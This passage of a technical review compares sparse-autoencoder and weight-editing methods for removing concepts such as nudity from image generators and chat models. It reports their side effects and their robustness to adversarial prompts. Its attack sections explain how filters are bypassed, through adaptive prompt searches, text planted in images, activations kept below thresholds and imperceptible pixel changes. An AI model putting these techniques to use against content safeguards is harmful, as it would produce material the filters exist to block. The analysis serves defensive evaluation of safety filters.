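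Most of the evidence on detection and control comes from language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For detection, a method had to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it, some of which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

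| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Choosing features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. The linear probe, a classifier trained on the activations, was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering.

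A direction that detects a concept perfectly can be the wrong one to edit along, as the two-atom example shows. If an activation combines only "person" = (1, 0) and "nudity" = (0.6, 0.8), multiplying its second number by 1.25 gives the exact amount of nudity, which is 1 for (2.6, 0.8) and 0 for a person alone. But this detector uses the direction (0, 1), not the direction of the nudity atom. Subtracting along (0, 1) until the detector gives zero leaves (2.6, 0), which contains 2.6 units of "person" instead of the original 2. A probe has this problem because it detects and edits along the same direction. An SAE avoids it in principle by detecting a feature with its encoder and editing with the feature's decoder atom, but the table shows that this was not enough.

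AxBench is only indirect evidence about filters, because it tests adding a concept to text, whereas a filter has to remove one from an image. Wu and colleagues also blame the SAEs' poor results partly on the labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas.

A closer parallel is *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by O'Brien and colleagues. According to Cassano and colleagues, editing features made a language model safer but worsened its results on unrelated benchmarks, whichever features the researchers edited. Cassano and colleagues also cite Mayne and colleagues, who found that useful steering vectors need negative amounts of some features, which an SAE can't represent.

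Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features that detect a concept also control it, using an SAE with 65,536 features trained on CLIP's image encoder. They scored how closely each feature matched a named concept. To measure control, they set the feature to a fixed value while LLaVA processed a blank white image, asked LLaVA to say in one word what the image showed, and compared the answer with the feature's name. Only 18.8% of the features scored above average on both measures. Another 19.9% had a clear meaning but little influence on the answer.

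By these counts, 49% of the features with a clear meaning were good at steering, compared with 41% of the others. A clear meaning is therefore a weak predictor of whether a feature will work as a control.

### How the defenders of feature editing respond

One reply is that the critics edited the wrong features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) relabeled the features of Gemma-2-9B's SAEs by matching them with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. For several sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA fine-tuning does on AxBench, although prompting still worked better. Also checking whether a feature affects the model's output improved the results only modestly, so features chosen mostly for detection did provide control.

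This seems to contradict AxBench, but the two studies chose their concepts differently. AxBench sampled its concepts from existing, automatically generated labels for the SAEs' features, while Jørgensen and Hansen assigned new labels and kept only the concepts that a feature matched best. A safety filter can't limit itself to concepts that a feature matches well. Kulkarni and colleagues found that their SAE had no feature for 27% to 45% of the concepts on two lists related to ImageNet, even though they had trained it on ImageNet pictures. They propose deleting the least useful features and training new ones for concepts that the user names, which raised their steering scores by 14.5% on average. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

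Kim and colleagues make a similar reply for image generators. They argue that edits cause harm because related concepts share features. Their SAE, SAEParate, adds an encoder layer and a loss term that makes feature values more alike for pictures of the same concept and less alike for pictures of different concepts. In the analysis of selected features, no two objects shared a feature. SAEParate removed 95.2% of objects and averaged 95.1% over the three UnlearnCanvas scores. The best result with patch replacement was 95.3%, so editing can match replacement on this benchmark when features are well separated.

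SAEParate also uses much smaller multipliers. For 18 of the 20 objects they were between −0.1 and −1, whereas SAeUron needed values as strong as −30. However, the rule applies the multiplier to the feature's mean value, which can differ between SAEs, so a smaller multiplier does not prove that the edit is gentler. Kim and colleagues' main tests don't include an artifact rate, and SAEParate's FID was slightly worse than SAeUron's (64.0 compared with 62.2).

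Removing one object in one style, such as dogs in cartoon style, required a larger negative multiplier. A multiplier of −1 removed only about 60% of these combinations, while −11 removed more than 96%. Kim and colleagues regard patch replacement as a solution to a separate problem, and a filter could use SAEParate's features to mark the patches to replace.

ConceptACP and PEAK use the SAE only to train the generator, so they don't edit features at run time. This answers the objection better for PEAK than for ConceptACP. Xiahou and colleagues create ConceptACP's training targets by multiplying features by negative numbers, so the generator learns to reproduce activations that may themselves be abnormal. They warn that strong factors can distort the image. For PEAK, Jiang and colleagues train the selected features only toward zero and hold the others near their original values, which should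 make the generator less likely to produce extreme activations.

### Nudity may be an easier case

How well editing works seems to depend on the concept. When Xiahou and colleagues suppressed a single feature in SDXL-Turbo, nudity disappeared from their example images. Suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches was not enough to remove them. The generator may therefore depend mostly on one feature to draw nudity but on several to draw a church.

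Patch replacement therefore had little advantage in removing nudity. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet made 743 detections without a filter, 18 with SAeUron's usual edit and 21 with patch replacement. Given NudeNet's errors, 18 and 21 are effectively equal, although detections of female breasts rose from 4 to 9. With SAEmnesia, patch replacement reduced detections from 47 to 27 when the filter used one feature, and from 9 to 7 when it used two.

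The counts don't measure image quality. With one feature, 98% of SAEmnesia's edited images had artifacts, and patch replacement lowered the rate to 39.7%. NudeNet can't detect nudity in an image too damaged to show a body, so some of the apparent success of feature editing may come from ruined images. The same problem affects other tests that count only detections. Patch replacement is clearly better here, but it still damages about four images in ten, which is far too many for a useful product.

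### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The published comparisons mostly test each filter at its chosen settings, so the filters differ in how much of the concept they remove as well as in how they remove it. A better experiment would use the same SAE, features and marked patches throughout and vary only the edit:

- multiply the features by negative numbers, at many strengths;
- do the same, then shrink each edited vector back to a normal length;
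- set the features to zero;
- replace the patches with unmarked ones.

For every edit and strength, people who don't know which method produced an image would judge whether the concept is still there and whether the picture is damaged. Damage should be compared between edits that remove the concept equally often. If Cassano and colleagues are right, patch replacement will cause less damage at every level of removal. If the shortened vectors do just as well, the problem is the size of the edits, and better tuning could fix it. Repeating the experiment with SAEParate's features would show whether separating the concepts is enough.

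A further test could check whether adding the atom makes the concept appear. The researchers would add the "horse" atom to patches of an image of an empty meadow, at a strength normal for pictures of horses, and compare the result with adding a random atom of the same size. If a horse appears only with the "horse" atom, that atom does more than detect horses. The researchers should choose the concepts in advance and include nudity, violence and ordinary people, in both photographs and paintings. Otherwise the result might hold only for concepts that the SAE already represents well.

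## Do the filters hold against adversarial prompts and images?

Most of the tests so far used prompts from people who weren't trying to defeat a filter. An adversarial prompt is designed to bring back a forbidden concept, often without any word that refers to it. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial inputs for which the concept appears in the output, and it depends heavily on what the attacker can see. A black-box attacker, such as a customer of an online service, can change the prompt and look at the resulting images. A white-box attacker can also see the weights and activations, and can use them to calculate which changes to the prompt are likely to work.

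### Why an internal filter might hold, and why it might not

A prompt that avoids the forbidden word can get past a word filter. A filter on activations has an advantage because, however strange the prompt, the generator can't draw a naked body unless its later layers receive something they treat as nudity. If those layers respond only to the "nudity" atom, avoiding the word doesn't help, because the atom must still become active to produce the image.

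But those layers may respond to directions the dictionary doesn't cover. Suppose the vectors in the earlier two-atom example have a third number, so that "person" is (1, 0, 0) and "nudity" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the next layer measures nudity in an activation (a, b, c) as 0.6a + 0.8b + 0.3c. The clothed person, (2, 0, 0), scores 1.2, and the nude person, (2.6, 0.8, 0), scores 2.2. If an attacker finds a prompt that produces (2, 0, 3), that activation scores 2.1, almost as much as the nude person. The dictionary has no atom for the third direction, so it decomposes this activation into two units of "person" and no "nudity". The 3 ends up in the reconstruction error, which SAeUron passes on unedited.

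An attacker might also keep the feature's activation just below the filter's threshold, or introduce the concept through a block that has no filter.

### SAeUron and SAEmnesia under attack

Cywiński and Deja reported a "minimal drop" in SAeUron's unlearning accuracy under UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack that changes only the prompt. Accuracy fell much more for the other methods, and Cywiński and Deja took this as a sign that those methods mainly mask concepts. In their SAEmnesia paper, Cassano and colleagues ran the same attack on the objects of UnlearnCanvas and found large drops for both SAE filters. They also tried a black-box attack, in which the attacker writes the prompts without access to the filtered model. The table shows the share of images in which the classifier did not find the removed object. The patch replacement rows come from Cassano and colleagues' later paper on detection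 and control.

| Filter | Before white-box attack | After | Before black-box attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7% | 34.2% | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| SAeUron, patches replaced | 84.6% | 28.3% | – | – |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6% | 57.5% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| SAEmnesia, patches replaced | 91.1% | 56.2% | – | – |

The white-box figures for the two original filters are identical in both papers, which share authors, so they count as one measurement.

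The results for SAeUron seem to conflict because the targets were different. Cywiński and Deja's "minimal drop" apparently refers to artistic styles, since they cover objects separately in an appendix. There they write that accuracy "drops significantly under attack", which agrees with the later test.

They attribute much of that drop to the classifier. When SAeUron removes an object and nothing takes its place, the classifier must still pick one of the benchmark's 20 objects, so its answer is largely random. The attack tries one prompt after another and counts as successful once the classifier picks the target. If every answer were an independent random guess, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed in 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of cases.

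In support of this explanation, Cywiński and Deja show examples of successful attacks where the image doesn't contain the object. They also report that the average CLIP similarity between the image and the object's name rose only from 0.2329 to 0.2403. But a difference of 0.01 can change whether Stable Diffusion's safety checker flags an image. Without the score for images that do show the object, it is hard to tell whether a rise of 0.0074 is negligible.

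Luck probably doesn't fully explain why SAEmnesia lost 40.1 points and SAeUron lost 49.5, since it should affect both filters about equally. Damaged images don't seem to explain SAEmnesia's better result either, because replacing patches made artifacts much rarer but barely changed accuracy after the attack. A classifier with many more categories would make lucky hits rare, and people could check whether the object is really in the image.

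The black-box figures better reflect how an operator would use these filters, because anyone with white-box access can detach the SAE instead of searching for adversarial prompts. The white-box result is still relevant to a hosted service because it suggests that prompts that can bypass the filters exist, and a patient customer might find some of them.

### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

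Concept Steerers, the filter that subtracts a phrase in the text encoder, has some of the best published results. Kim and Ghadiyaram tested it for nudity on four sets of adversarial prompts, and the attacks succeeded 4.28% of the time on average. Their table gives an average of 87.05% for the unprotected model, although the four figures in that row average 88.05%. With TraSCE, the next best method that doesn't change the model's weights, the attack success rate was 5.75%. With MACE, which edits the weights, it was only 1.68%, but MACE's images matched harmless prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 28.7 compared with 30.8 for Concept Steerers.

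Two details of the test favor Concept Steerers. Kim and Ghadiyaram set λ to −0.7 for the adversarial prompts and to −0.5 for ordinary ones. An operator doesn't know in advance which prompts are adversarial, so every prompt would need the stronger setting, which alters images more. One of the four sets, UnlearnDiffAtk, starts from I2P prompts, so the SAE was probably trained on the undisguised versions.

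A bigger problem is that the prompts seem to have been fixed, meaning that every method got the same prompts, found in advance by searching against another model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches again for each protected model. Lee and colleagues tested many of the same methods against UnlearnDiffAtk as a white-box attack, and the success rates were far higher.

| Method | Kim and Ghadiyaram | Lee and colleagues |
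|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69.7% | 78.2% |
| ESD | 15.5% | 74.7% |
| UCE | 9.9% | 35.2% |
| MACE | 2.8% | 41.0% |
| TraSCE | 0.7% | 16.9% |

ESD stops most attacks according to the first column but almost none according to the second. Both tests used NudeNet with the same cut-off, and the rates for the unprotected model are fairly close. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Kim and Ghadiyaram used fixed prompts, while Lee and colleagues searched for new prompts for each model.

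Testing with fixed prompts makes a defense look stronger than it is, for two reasons. An adversarial prompt often depends on small quirks of the model it was made for, so almost any change to the model can break it, even if the model still contains the concept. In a fixed test, the attacker also gets only one attempt per request. Suppose a filter stops 98% of disguised prompts. On a fixed set, 2% of attacks succeed, but an attacker who can try 100 independent prompts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance that at least one gets through.

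White-box tests can overstate robustness too. In the test of SAeUron and SAEmnesia, the attacker searched for prompts that make the filtered model draw the object. An attacker who knew which features the filter relies on could search for prompts that also leave those features inactive. Neither of Cassano and colleagues' papers describes such an attack, so the drops to 34.2% and 57.5% may not be the worst case.

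### A more robust competitor without a dictionary

Xiahou and colleagues compared ConceptACP, which uses an SAE to produce training targets for one block, with several other methods on SDXL-Turbo. ConceptPrune, which prunes neurons instead of using a dictionary, was the most robust. The table shows attack success rates. MMA is a set of adversarial prompts for nudity, and the last column averages the rates for nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes.

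| Method | MMA, nudity | UnlearnDiffAtk, nudity | UnlearnDiffAtk, four concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected SDXL-Turbo | 42.0% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| ESD | 38.2% | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| UCE | 36.7% | 30.4% | 17.9% |
| SAeUron | 11.5% | 18.1% | 25.0% |
| ConceptACP | 16.6% | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| ConceptPrune | 6.3% | 1.4% | 8.3% |

Pruning may be more robust because it disables neurons regardless of the prompt, and disables more of them than it needs to. It also produced worse images, with an average FID of 37.4 at four denoising steps, compared with 30.5 for ConceptACP. A dictionary's precision is attractive but could be a weakness under attack, since editing only a few features leaves more of the network available to the attacker.

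This is a weak test because the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts produced the target concept in fewer than a third of SDXL-Turbo's images even without a defense. Xiahou and colleagues note that these prompts transfer poorly between generators. SAeUron gave no protection for parachutes, where the attack succeeded 34.2% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the unprotected model.

### Training for robustness and what it costs

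The most direct way to resist attacks is to include them in training, which Lee and colleagues' text-encoder edit, HiRM, doesn't do. The version that moves unwanted prompts toward a safer meaning let through 3.3% of MMA prompts and 19.0% of white-box attacks. Whether it looks safer than MACE depends on the attack, since MACE let through 1.6% of MMA prompts but 41.0% of white-box attacks.

Some methods in the same comparison were more robust, but their images matched harmless captions less closely. SalUn let through 9.8% of white-box attacks, and its CLIP score on harmless captions was 0.293, compared with 0.306 for HiRM and 0.315 for the unprotected model. RECE, which extends UCE with adversarial training, let through 0.4% of MMA prompts, but its CLIP score was 0.277. RECE's safety results may also be partly due to the detector. When a multimodal language model replaced NudeNet as the judge,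 RECE did worse than a second version of HiRM that it had previously matched.

HiRM can be combined with edits to the denoiser. On the newer generator Flux, ESD alone let through 41.1% of one set of black-box prompts, and the HiRM encoder alone let through 37.9%. Together they let through 12.6%, with almost no change in CLIP score. The two edits apparently miss different prompts, which is a good reason to filter in more than one place. HiRM alone may have been weaker here because it doesn't change Flux's second text encoder.

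Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, do train against attacks. Their method, S-GRACE, alternates between two stages. In the first, it looks for inputs that still make the current model produce the concept. In the second, it retrains the text encoder on those inputs. For each adversarial input a, the second stage minimizes

[1 + cos(T₀(t), T(a))] + α[1 − cos(T₀(a), T(a))] + β‖T₀(h) − T(h)‖²

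where T is the encoder in training, T₀ the original, t the name of the concept and h a harmless phrase that often appears with it. (The method averages over several adversarial inputs and harmless phrases.) The first term pushes the adversarial input away from the concept. The second keeps it near its old embedding, so that it ends up at a related meaning instead of an arbitrary one. The third keeps harmless phrases where they were.

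The next table gives the results for nudity. The first column averages the results for ordinary prompts and three kinds of attack. CCE is another white-box attack, in which the attacker can feed the model a vector of their choosing in place of a word. R.A.C.E., AdvUnlearn and STEREO also train against attacks.

| Method | Average success rate | CCE success rate | CLIP score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
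| Unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.1% | – | 31.34 | – |
| ESD | 48.8% | – | 30.12 | 40 minutes |
| R.A.C.E. | 30.2% | 71.1% | 29.42 | 72 minutes |
| STEREO | 18.0% | 5.6% | 30.23 | 40 minutes |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.4% | 57.8% | 29.30 | 19.5 hours |
| S-GRACE | 8.8% | 59.9% | 29.44 | 4 minutes |

S-GRACE is the most robust method in the first column but fails against CCE in most cases. STEREO withstands CCE because it trains on inputs found by that attack. Training against attacks therefore protects mainly against similar ones, and a low rate in such a table is weak evidence of robustness to attacks that weren't tested.

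S-GRACE also works less well for harms that are harder to picture. The average attack success rate against it was 22.5% for violence and 50.7% for illegal activity, compared with 0% to 2% for objects and painting styles. Only 12.2% of ordinary prompts for illegal activity got through. Yin and colleagues trace the weaker results to the first stage, where the inputs it found for violence and illegal activity drifted from the intended meaning, so the encoder's training didn't cover the real gaps.

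Robustness in one generator doesn't fully carry over to another, which matters for every defense that relies on a shared encoder. With the new encoder, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 12.7% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 22.7% on version 1.5, and 44.0% on DreamShaper, a customized version of Stable Diffusion.

Resistance to attacks is of little use if the model can no longer generate good images. When Yin and colleagues removed either the second or the third term of the loss, UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded, but the CLIP score fell to about 16 and FID rose from 15 to around 90. They call such a model "trivially robust". Doubling the number of adversarial inputs had a smaller effect of the same kind, lowering the attack's success rate from 12.7% to 12.0% and the CLIP score from 29.44 to 29.21.

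### Words and small changes in images

Filters that read images are also vulnerable to changes in the picture. A typographic attack adds writing to the picture and requires no access to the model. For example, a paper label with the word "iPod" can make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. SpLiCE similarly tends to list the words on a sign before the objects around it. If a filter matches images against a concept list, a harmless caption written across an explicit picture could pull the embedding away from "nude". In a sparse decomposition, the caption could also strengthen a harmless atom, such as the "life drawing" atom in the earlier example, and reduce the weight on "nudity".

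SAE features offer a possible defense. In *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's vision encoder and suppressed selected features to make the encoder less sensitive to misleading text. This improved recognition of the objects in the pictures and worked best in the middle layers. They found that only 10% to 15% of the features could be steered. The test used ordinary objects, so it doesn't show that a safety filter would become more reliable. A moderation system also can't ignore writing, because the harmful part of an image may be a slogan or a typed request.

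A common way to attack chat models that read pictures is to ask a harmless question and put the part the model would refuse as text into the image as typed words. DACO, the filter that decomposes a chat model's activations, did well on MM-SafetyBench, which has many such images. But both of its safety benchmarks consist of ready-made inputs, so its scores, like those on fixed prompts, don't measure how well it resists attacks designed against it. An attacker who knew the design could try to get an answer that turns harmful only after the first 50 tokens, when DACO stops intervening, or ask about a specific crime whose atom lies outside the broad "undesirable" group.

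With white-box access, an attacker can also change many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. SAE features are likely to be sensitive to such changes. Before TopK, a feature's value is essentially a dot product between the activation and one row of the encoder matrix. If all 768 entries of a CLIP embedding change slightly, each in the direction that lowers the feature, the combined effect can be as much as √768 ≈ 28 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size. TopK can then turn a small shift into a large one. If the "nudity" feature ranks 32nd with a value of 0.50, and the next feature has 0.49, a drop of 0.02 removes it from the top 32 and sets its value to zero.

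No published test of a safety dictionary appears to have measured whether an attacker can produce such shifts by changing pixels without visibly changing the picture. Such a test would alter explicit and violent images in ways people can't see, then count how often the relevant features fall below the filter's threshold. Good accuracy on unaltered images is not evidence that this kind of image filter can withstand an attacker.

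## What else disappears when a concept is removed?

Some filters withstand attacks partly because they remove more than their target. This over-removal takes four forms:

- Related concepts suffer. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) removed "koala" from several models, which then could no longer draw a tree kangaroo accurately.
- Other parts of the same picture change. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) removed "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird. The model drew a wooden bird.
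- Overall image quality falls. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) compares two strengths of one edit against nudity. The stronger version lowered the count of exposed body parts from 224 to 180 but worsened FID on everyday captions from 27.33 to 29.64.
- Lawful content that resembles the target disappears, such as swimwear, surgical photographs or paintings of nudes. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) found that edits against harmful content with ESD reduced recognition of harmless look-alikes from 63% to 48%.

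An edit can score better on counts of exposed body parts by removing lawful content. In the test of the two strengths, 330 of the 1,234 detections for the unmodified model were armpits, so an edit that put everyone in long sleeves would have improved the score.

### Why the damage spreads

Overlap between atoms is one reason a filter can alter harmless images. In the two-atom example, "person" is (1, 0) and "nudity" is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a filter measures nudity as the dot product with the nudity atom and lowers any value above 1.5. The nude person, (2.6, 0.8), scores 2.2, so the filter lowers the score. A clothed person, (2, 0), scores 1.2 and stays unchanged. But a close-up portrait with three units of "person", (3, 0), scores 1.8, so the filter alters it even though it contains no nudity.

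Several concepts can also share a feature, like the one for heads that made SAeUron remove dogs along with cats. Nudity and "person" are hard to separate for a similar reason, and ConceptACP's edit against nudity sometimes removed the whole person. Xiahou and colleagues found that people remained intact in images for other prompts and that milder suppression reduced the problem. The edited model also still produced some sexually suggestive images.

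Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can avoid such damage entirely. They treat a concept as a region, made up of the activations at one cross-attention block for all prompts that produce the concept. The number κ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. The argument has three steps:

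1. After a successful edit, no prompt produces the target with a probability above ε.
2. If that probability can change by at most L per unit of movement in the activations, the edit must move every activation in the target's region by at least (1 − ε)/L.
3. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the region, so their activations move by at least κ(1 − ε)/L on average.

The third step does not follow from overlap alone and needs an additional regularity assumption. κ is a share of the target's region, whereas the average movement is taken over all other concepts. If "horse" overlapped completely with "donkey" but with none of a thousand other concepts, the average movement could be tiny. The bound is also on movement in the activations, which doesn't always ruin an image.

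The experiments support the more modest claim that overlap helps predict damage. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wang and colleagues estimated κ at 0.27 for "castle" and 0.89 for "dog". They then removed each concept with STEREO, which trains against prompts that bring a concept back. The model kept 32% of its ability to draw related concepts after "castle" was removed, but only 2% after "dog" was removed. The trend was much weaker across five other objects and four methods, where average retention fell from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. All the targets were ordinary objects, so the size of the effect for nudity or violence is unknown.

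A better text encoder may not solve the problem. One of the text encoders in the newer generator Flux showed no measurable overlap between the target objects and their neighbors. Yet after ESD removed dogs, cats or castles, Flux retained only 36% to 41% of related concepts, compared with over 95% of unrelated ones. Some of the entanglement must therefore arise in the denoiser.

### Damage to related concepts

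Amara and colleagues' benchmark, EraseBench, contains more than 100 concepts, grouped by their relationships. An experimenter removes a concept such as "cat", then prompts the model for cats, for synonyms such as "kitten" and for similar animals such as tigers. CLIP classifies the images. Efficacy is the share of images prompted with the removed concept that CLIP still classifies as that concept. Generality is the same share for synonyms, and lower is better for both. Sensitivity is the share of images prompted with similar concepts that CLIP classifies correctly, which should stay high.

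The table gives the averages for ten objects and the sensitivity for 15 artists. Receler attaches small modules to the model and trains them against adversarial prompts.

| Method | Efficacy, objects | Generality, objects | Sensitivity, objects | Sensitivity, artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
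| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% |

UCE protects similar objects almost completely, but it leaves the target recognizable in 42% of images. The other methods remove the target more thoroughly but lose about 20 points on similar objects. Artists are harder to separate than objects. Removing Degas, for instance, also changed the model's imitations of Mary Cassatt.

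Even when an edited model draws the right thing, the picture may have misaligned limbs, cropped bodies or blurred details. Eleven volunteers compared 50 pairs of images of concepts that the edit was not meant to remove. They mostly preferred the original model's images to UCE's for overall quality and lack of distortion.

One remedy is to give the method a list of neighboring concepts to preserve. Amara and colleagues removed "cat" while adding "tiger", "panther" and other similar animals to the preserve list one by one. Images of these animals improved, but some distortions remained and cats gradually reappeared. Listing unrelated things such as houses and boats didn't prevent the distortions. An operator who puts swimwear on the preserve list of a nudity filter could face a similar choice between distorted images of swimwear and the return of nudity.

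### Parents, children and stray attributes

Saha and colleagues arranged 79 everyday objects under 11 parent concepts, such as "vehicle" for "car" and "bus". Each prompt can add one of three sizes, one of three colors and one of three materials, or leave any of them out. This gives 4³ = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. Removing "car" should also remove its child "red car" but leave "bus" intact.

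With CLIP as the judge, six removal methods reduced the share of images that showed the removed content from 93% to between 23% and 34%. The share of images that correctly showed other content also fell, from 92% to between 53% and 67%. The loss was greatest for concepts closely related to the removed one. After "blue couch" was removed, for example, the model failed to draw a blue chair under every method.

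Removing a broad concept, on the other hand, often had little effect on the narrower concepts within it. After "vehicle" was removed, prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle more than 90% of the time. An edit can therefore damage a related concept and still leave much of its target in place.

Saha and colleagues used prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant" to measure how often the first object's attribute also appeared on the second. This happened in 35% of images before any edit, and in 52% to 61% after the first object was removed from the model, depending on the method. For a prompt with a wooden bench and a bird, maps of the model's attention suggest that the attention weight of "wooden" moves to the bird when "bench" no longer produces a bench. The test covers only sizes, colors and materials, so it is unclear whether a word like "bloody" would move in the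 same way.

### Do dictionary methods do less damage?

The object test of UnlearnCanvas gives the most direct comparison between SAE filters and weight edits.

| Method | Target object removed | Other objects retained | Styles retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.31% | 39.35% | 34.67% |
| ESD | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| SalUn | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |
| SAeUron | 84.23% | 90.05% | 76.78% |
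| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% |

The SAeUron row comes from a version of Cywiński and Deja's paper that averages results over five random seeds. Its style score is far below the one discussed earlier and close to what Cassano and colleagues found in their rerun, so their result now looks less like an outlier.

Both SAE filters retained far more than UCE and ESD, but SalUn, which retrains weights without a dictionary, retained the most. UCE's FID of 182, compared with about 61 for SalUn and SAeUron, suggests that broken images account for much of its high removal score. If an edit ruined every image and the classifier guessed at random among the benchmark's 20 objects, the edit would still score about 95% on removal.

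UCE preserved related concepts better than any other method in EraseBench and in tests by Saha and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Those tests used ordinary Stable Diffusion, whereas UnlearnCanvas uses its own fine-tuned version. UCE's results also depend heavily on its preserve list. The 39.35% therefore shows a risk in one setup, but it is a poor estimate of what weight edits do in general.

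SAeUron did worse in the test by Wang and colleagues, who compared 13 methods on up to five objects. Some prompts named the target, and others only described its surroundings, such as a jockey at a racetrack for "horse". The retention scores are relative to the unmodified model.

| Method | Target removed when named | Target appears when only implied | Related concepts retained | Unrelated concepts retained |
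|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% | 89.2% |

None of the 13 methods removed more than 90% of the targets while retaining more than 80% of related concepts. SAeUron did worse than UCE in every column. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAeUron, because the released SAE did not cover "castle", the object with the least overlap, so SAeUron's average leaves it out. Its retention also varied between objects, with a standard deviation of 38 points. Still, these results give no reason to think that using a dictionary is enough to protect related concepts. How well the dictionary separates them from the target probably matters more.

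### Removing many concepts in turn

A safety policy usually covers many concepts, and the damage from removing them can accumulate. When Cywiński and Deja removed six artistic styles one after another, SAeURON retained much more of the other content than competing methods did. Objects are harder to remove without damaging other content. In the earlier test with nine objects, even SAEmnesia ended up failing about four in ten retention tests.

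Edits can also interfere with each other in ways that removal scores don't show. When Xiahou and colleagues combined ConceptACP's edits against nudity and Van Gogh's style, both edits still worked, but FID in the nudity test worsened from 89.8 to 106.1. For churches and parachutes, FID rose from about 50 to 66.6.

Which concepts are removed together also matters. Amara and colleagues used an automatic score for freedom from visible defects, where higher is better. The score was 71.9% when they removed one concept, 78.3% when they also removed its synonyms, and 71.4% when they instead added unrelated concepts. This suggests that an operator should group "nude" with "naked" and treat "weapon" separately, although the test did not cover those concepts.

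Saha and colleagues found that removing the 63 variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", one at a time suppressed the object better than removing them all at once. But they compared the two procedures only by how well the target disappeared, so removing variants one at a time may also do more damage to other concepts.

### Why FID and CLIP scores miss the damage

Most tests of nudity filters measure side effects with FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions, but a good average score does not show that a filter preserves other concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, concludes that its edit preserves other concepts effectively because its FID is 14.20, compared with 15.52 for the next best method.

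If 1% of the captions mention swimwear and an edit ruins all of those images, lowering their CLIP score from 31 to 20, the average score falls by only 0.11. SAeUron's nudity filter lowered the average by 0.45, which looked like a minor loss.

FID has the same weakness. It compares the average and the spread of image features across two collections of images. If an edit changes 1% of the original model's images, the average moves only 1% as far as it would if every image changed in the same way. FID squares this distance, so the average's contribution to the score is only a ten-thousandth as large.

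FID can improve while removing a concept damages related ones. In EMMA, which covers 206 concepts, Wei and colleagues used ESD to remove everyday objects. FID improved from 42.85 to 34.81 (lower is better), while recognition of similar objects fell from 94.5% to 74.6%.

EMMA also includes seven categories of harmful content. Wei and colleagues measured retention with ordinary objects and, separately, with harmless concepts that look like the target.

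| Method | Harmful content absent when named | Ordinary objects retained | Harmless look-alikes retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 47.1% | 95.1% | 63.1% |
| UCE | 62.4% | 93.0% | 61.9% |
| MACE | 81.4% | 95.3% | 57.0% |
| ESD | 80.5% | 92.2% | 48.0% |

With ESD, ordinary objects lost 3 points and look-alikes lost 15. A test on everyday captions would mostly capture the smaller loss. MACE removed slightly more than ESD and did less harm to look-alikes, so some of the damage is avoidable. These figures are averages over the seven categories, so they don't show how a hospital's surgical photographs or a clothing company's swimwear would fare.

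### Effects on different groups of people

Removing a concept may also change who appears in a picture when the prompt doesn't specify a group. To test this, Wei and colleagues generated images from neutral prompts such as "a person" and from matching prompts for men and women. Their gender score is the average of

sim(neutral, man) − sim(neutral, woman)

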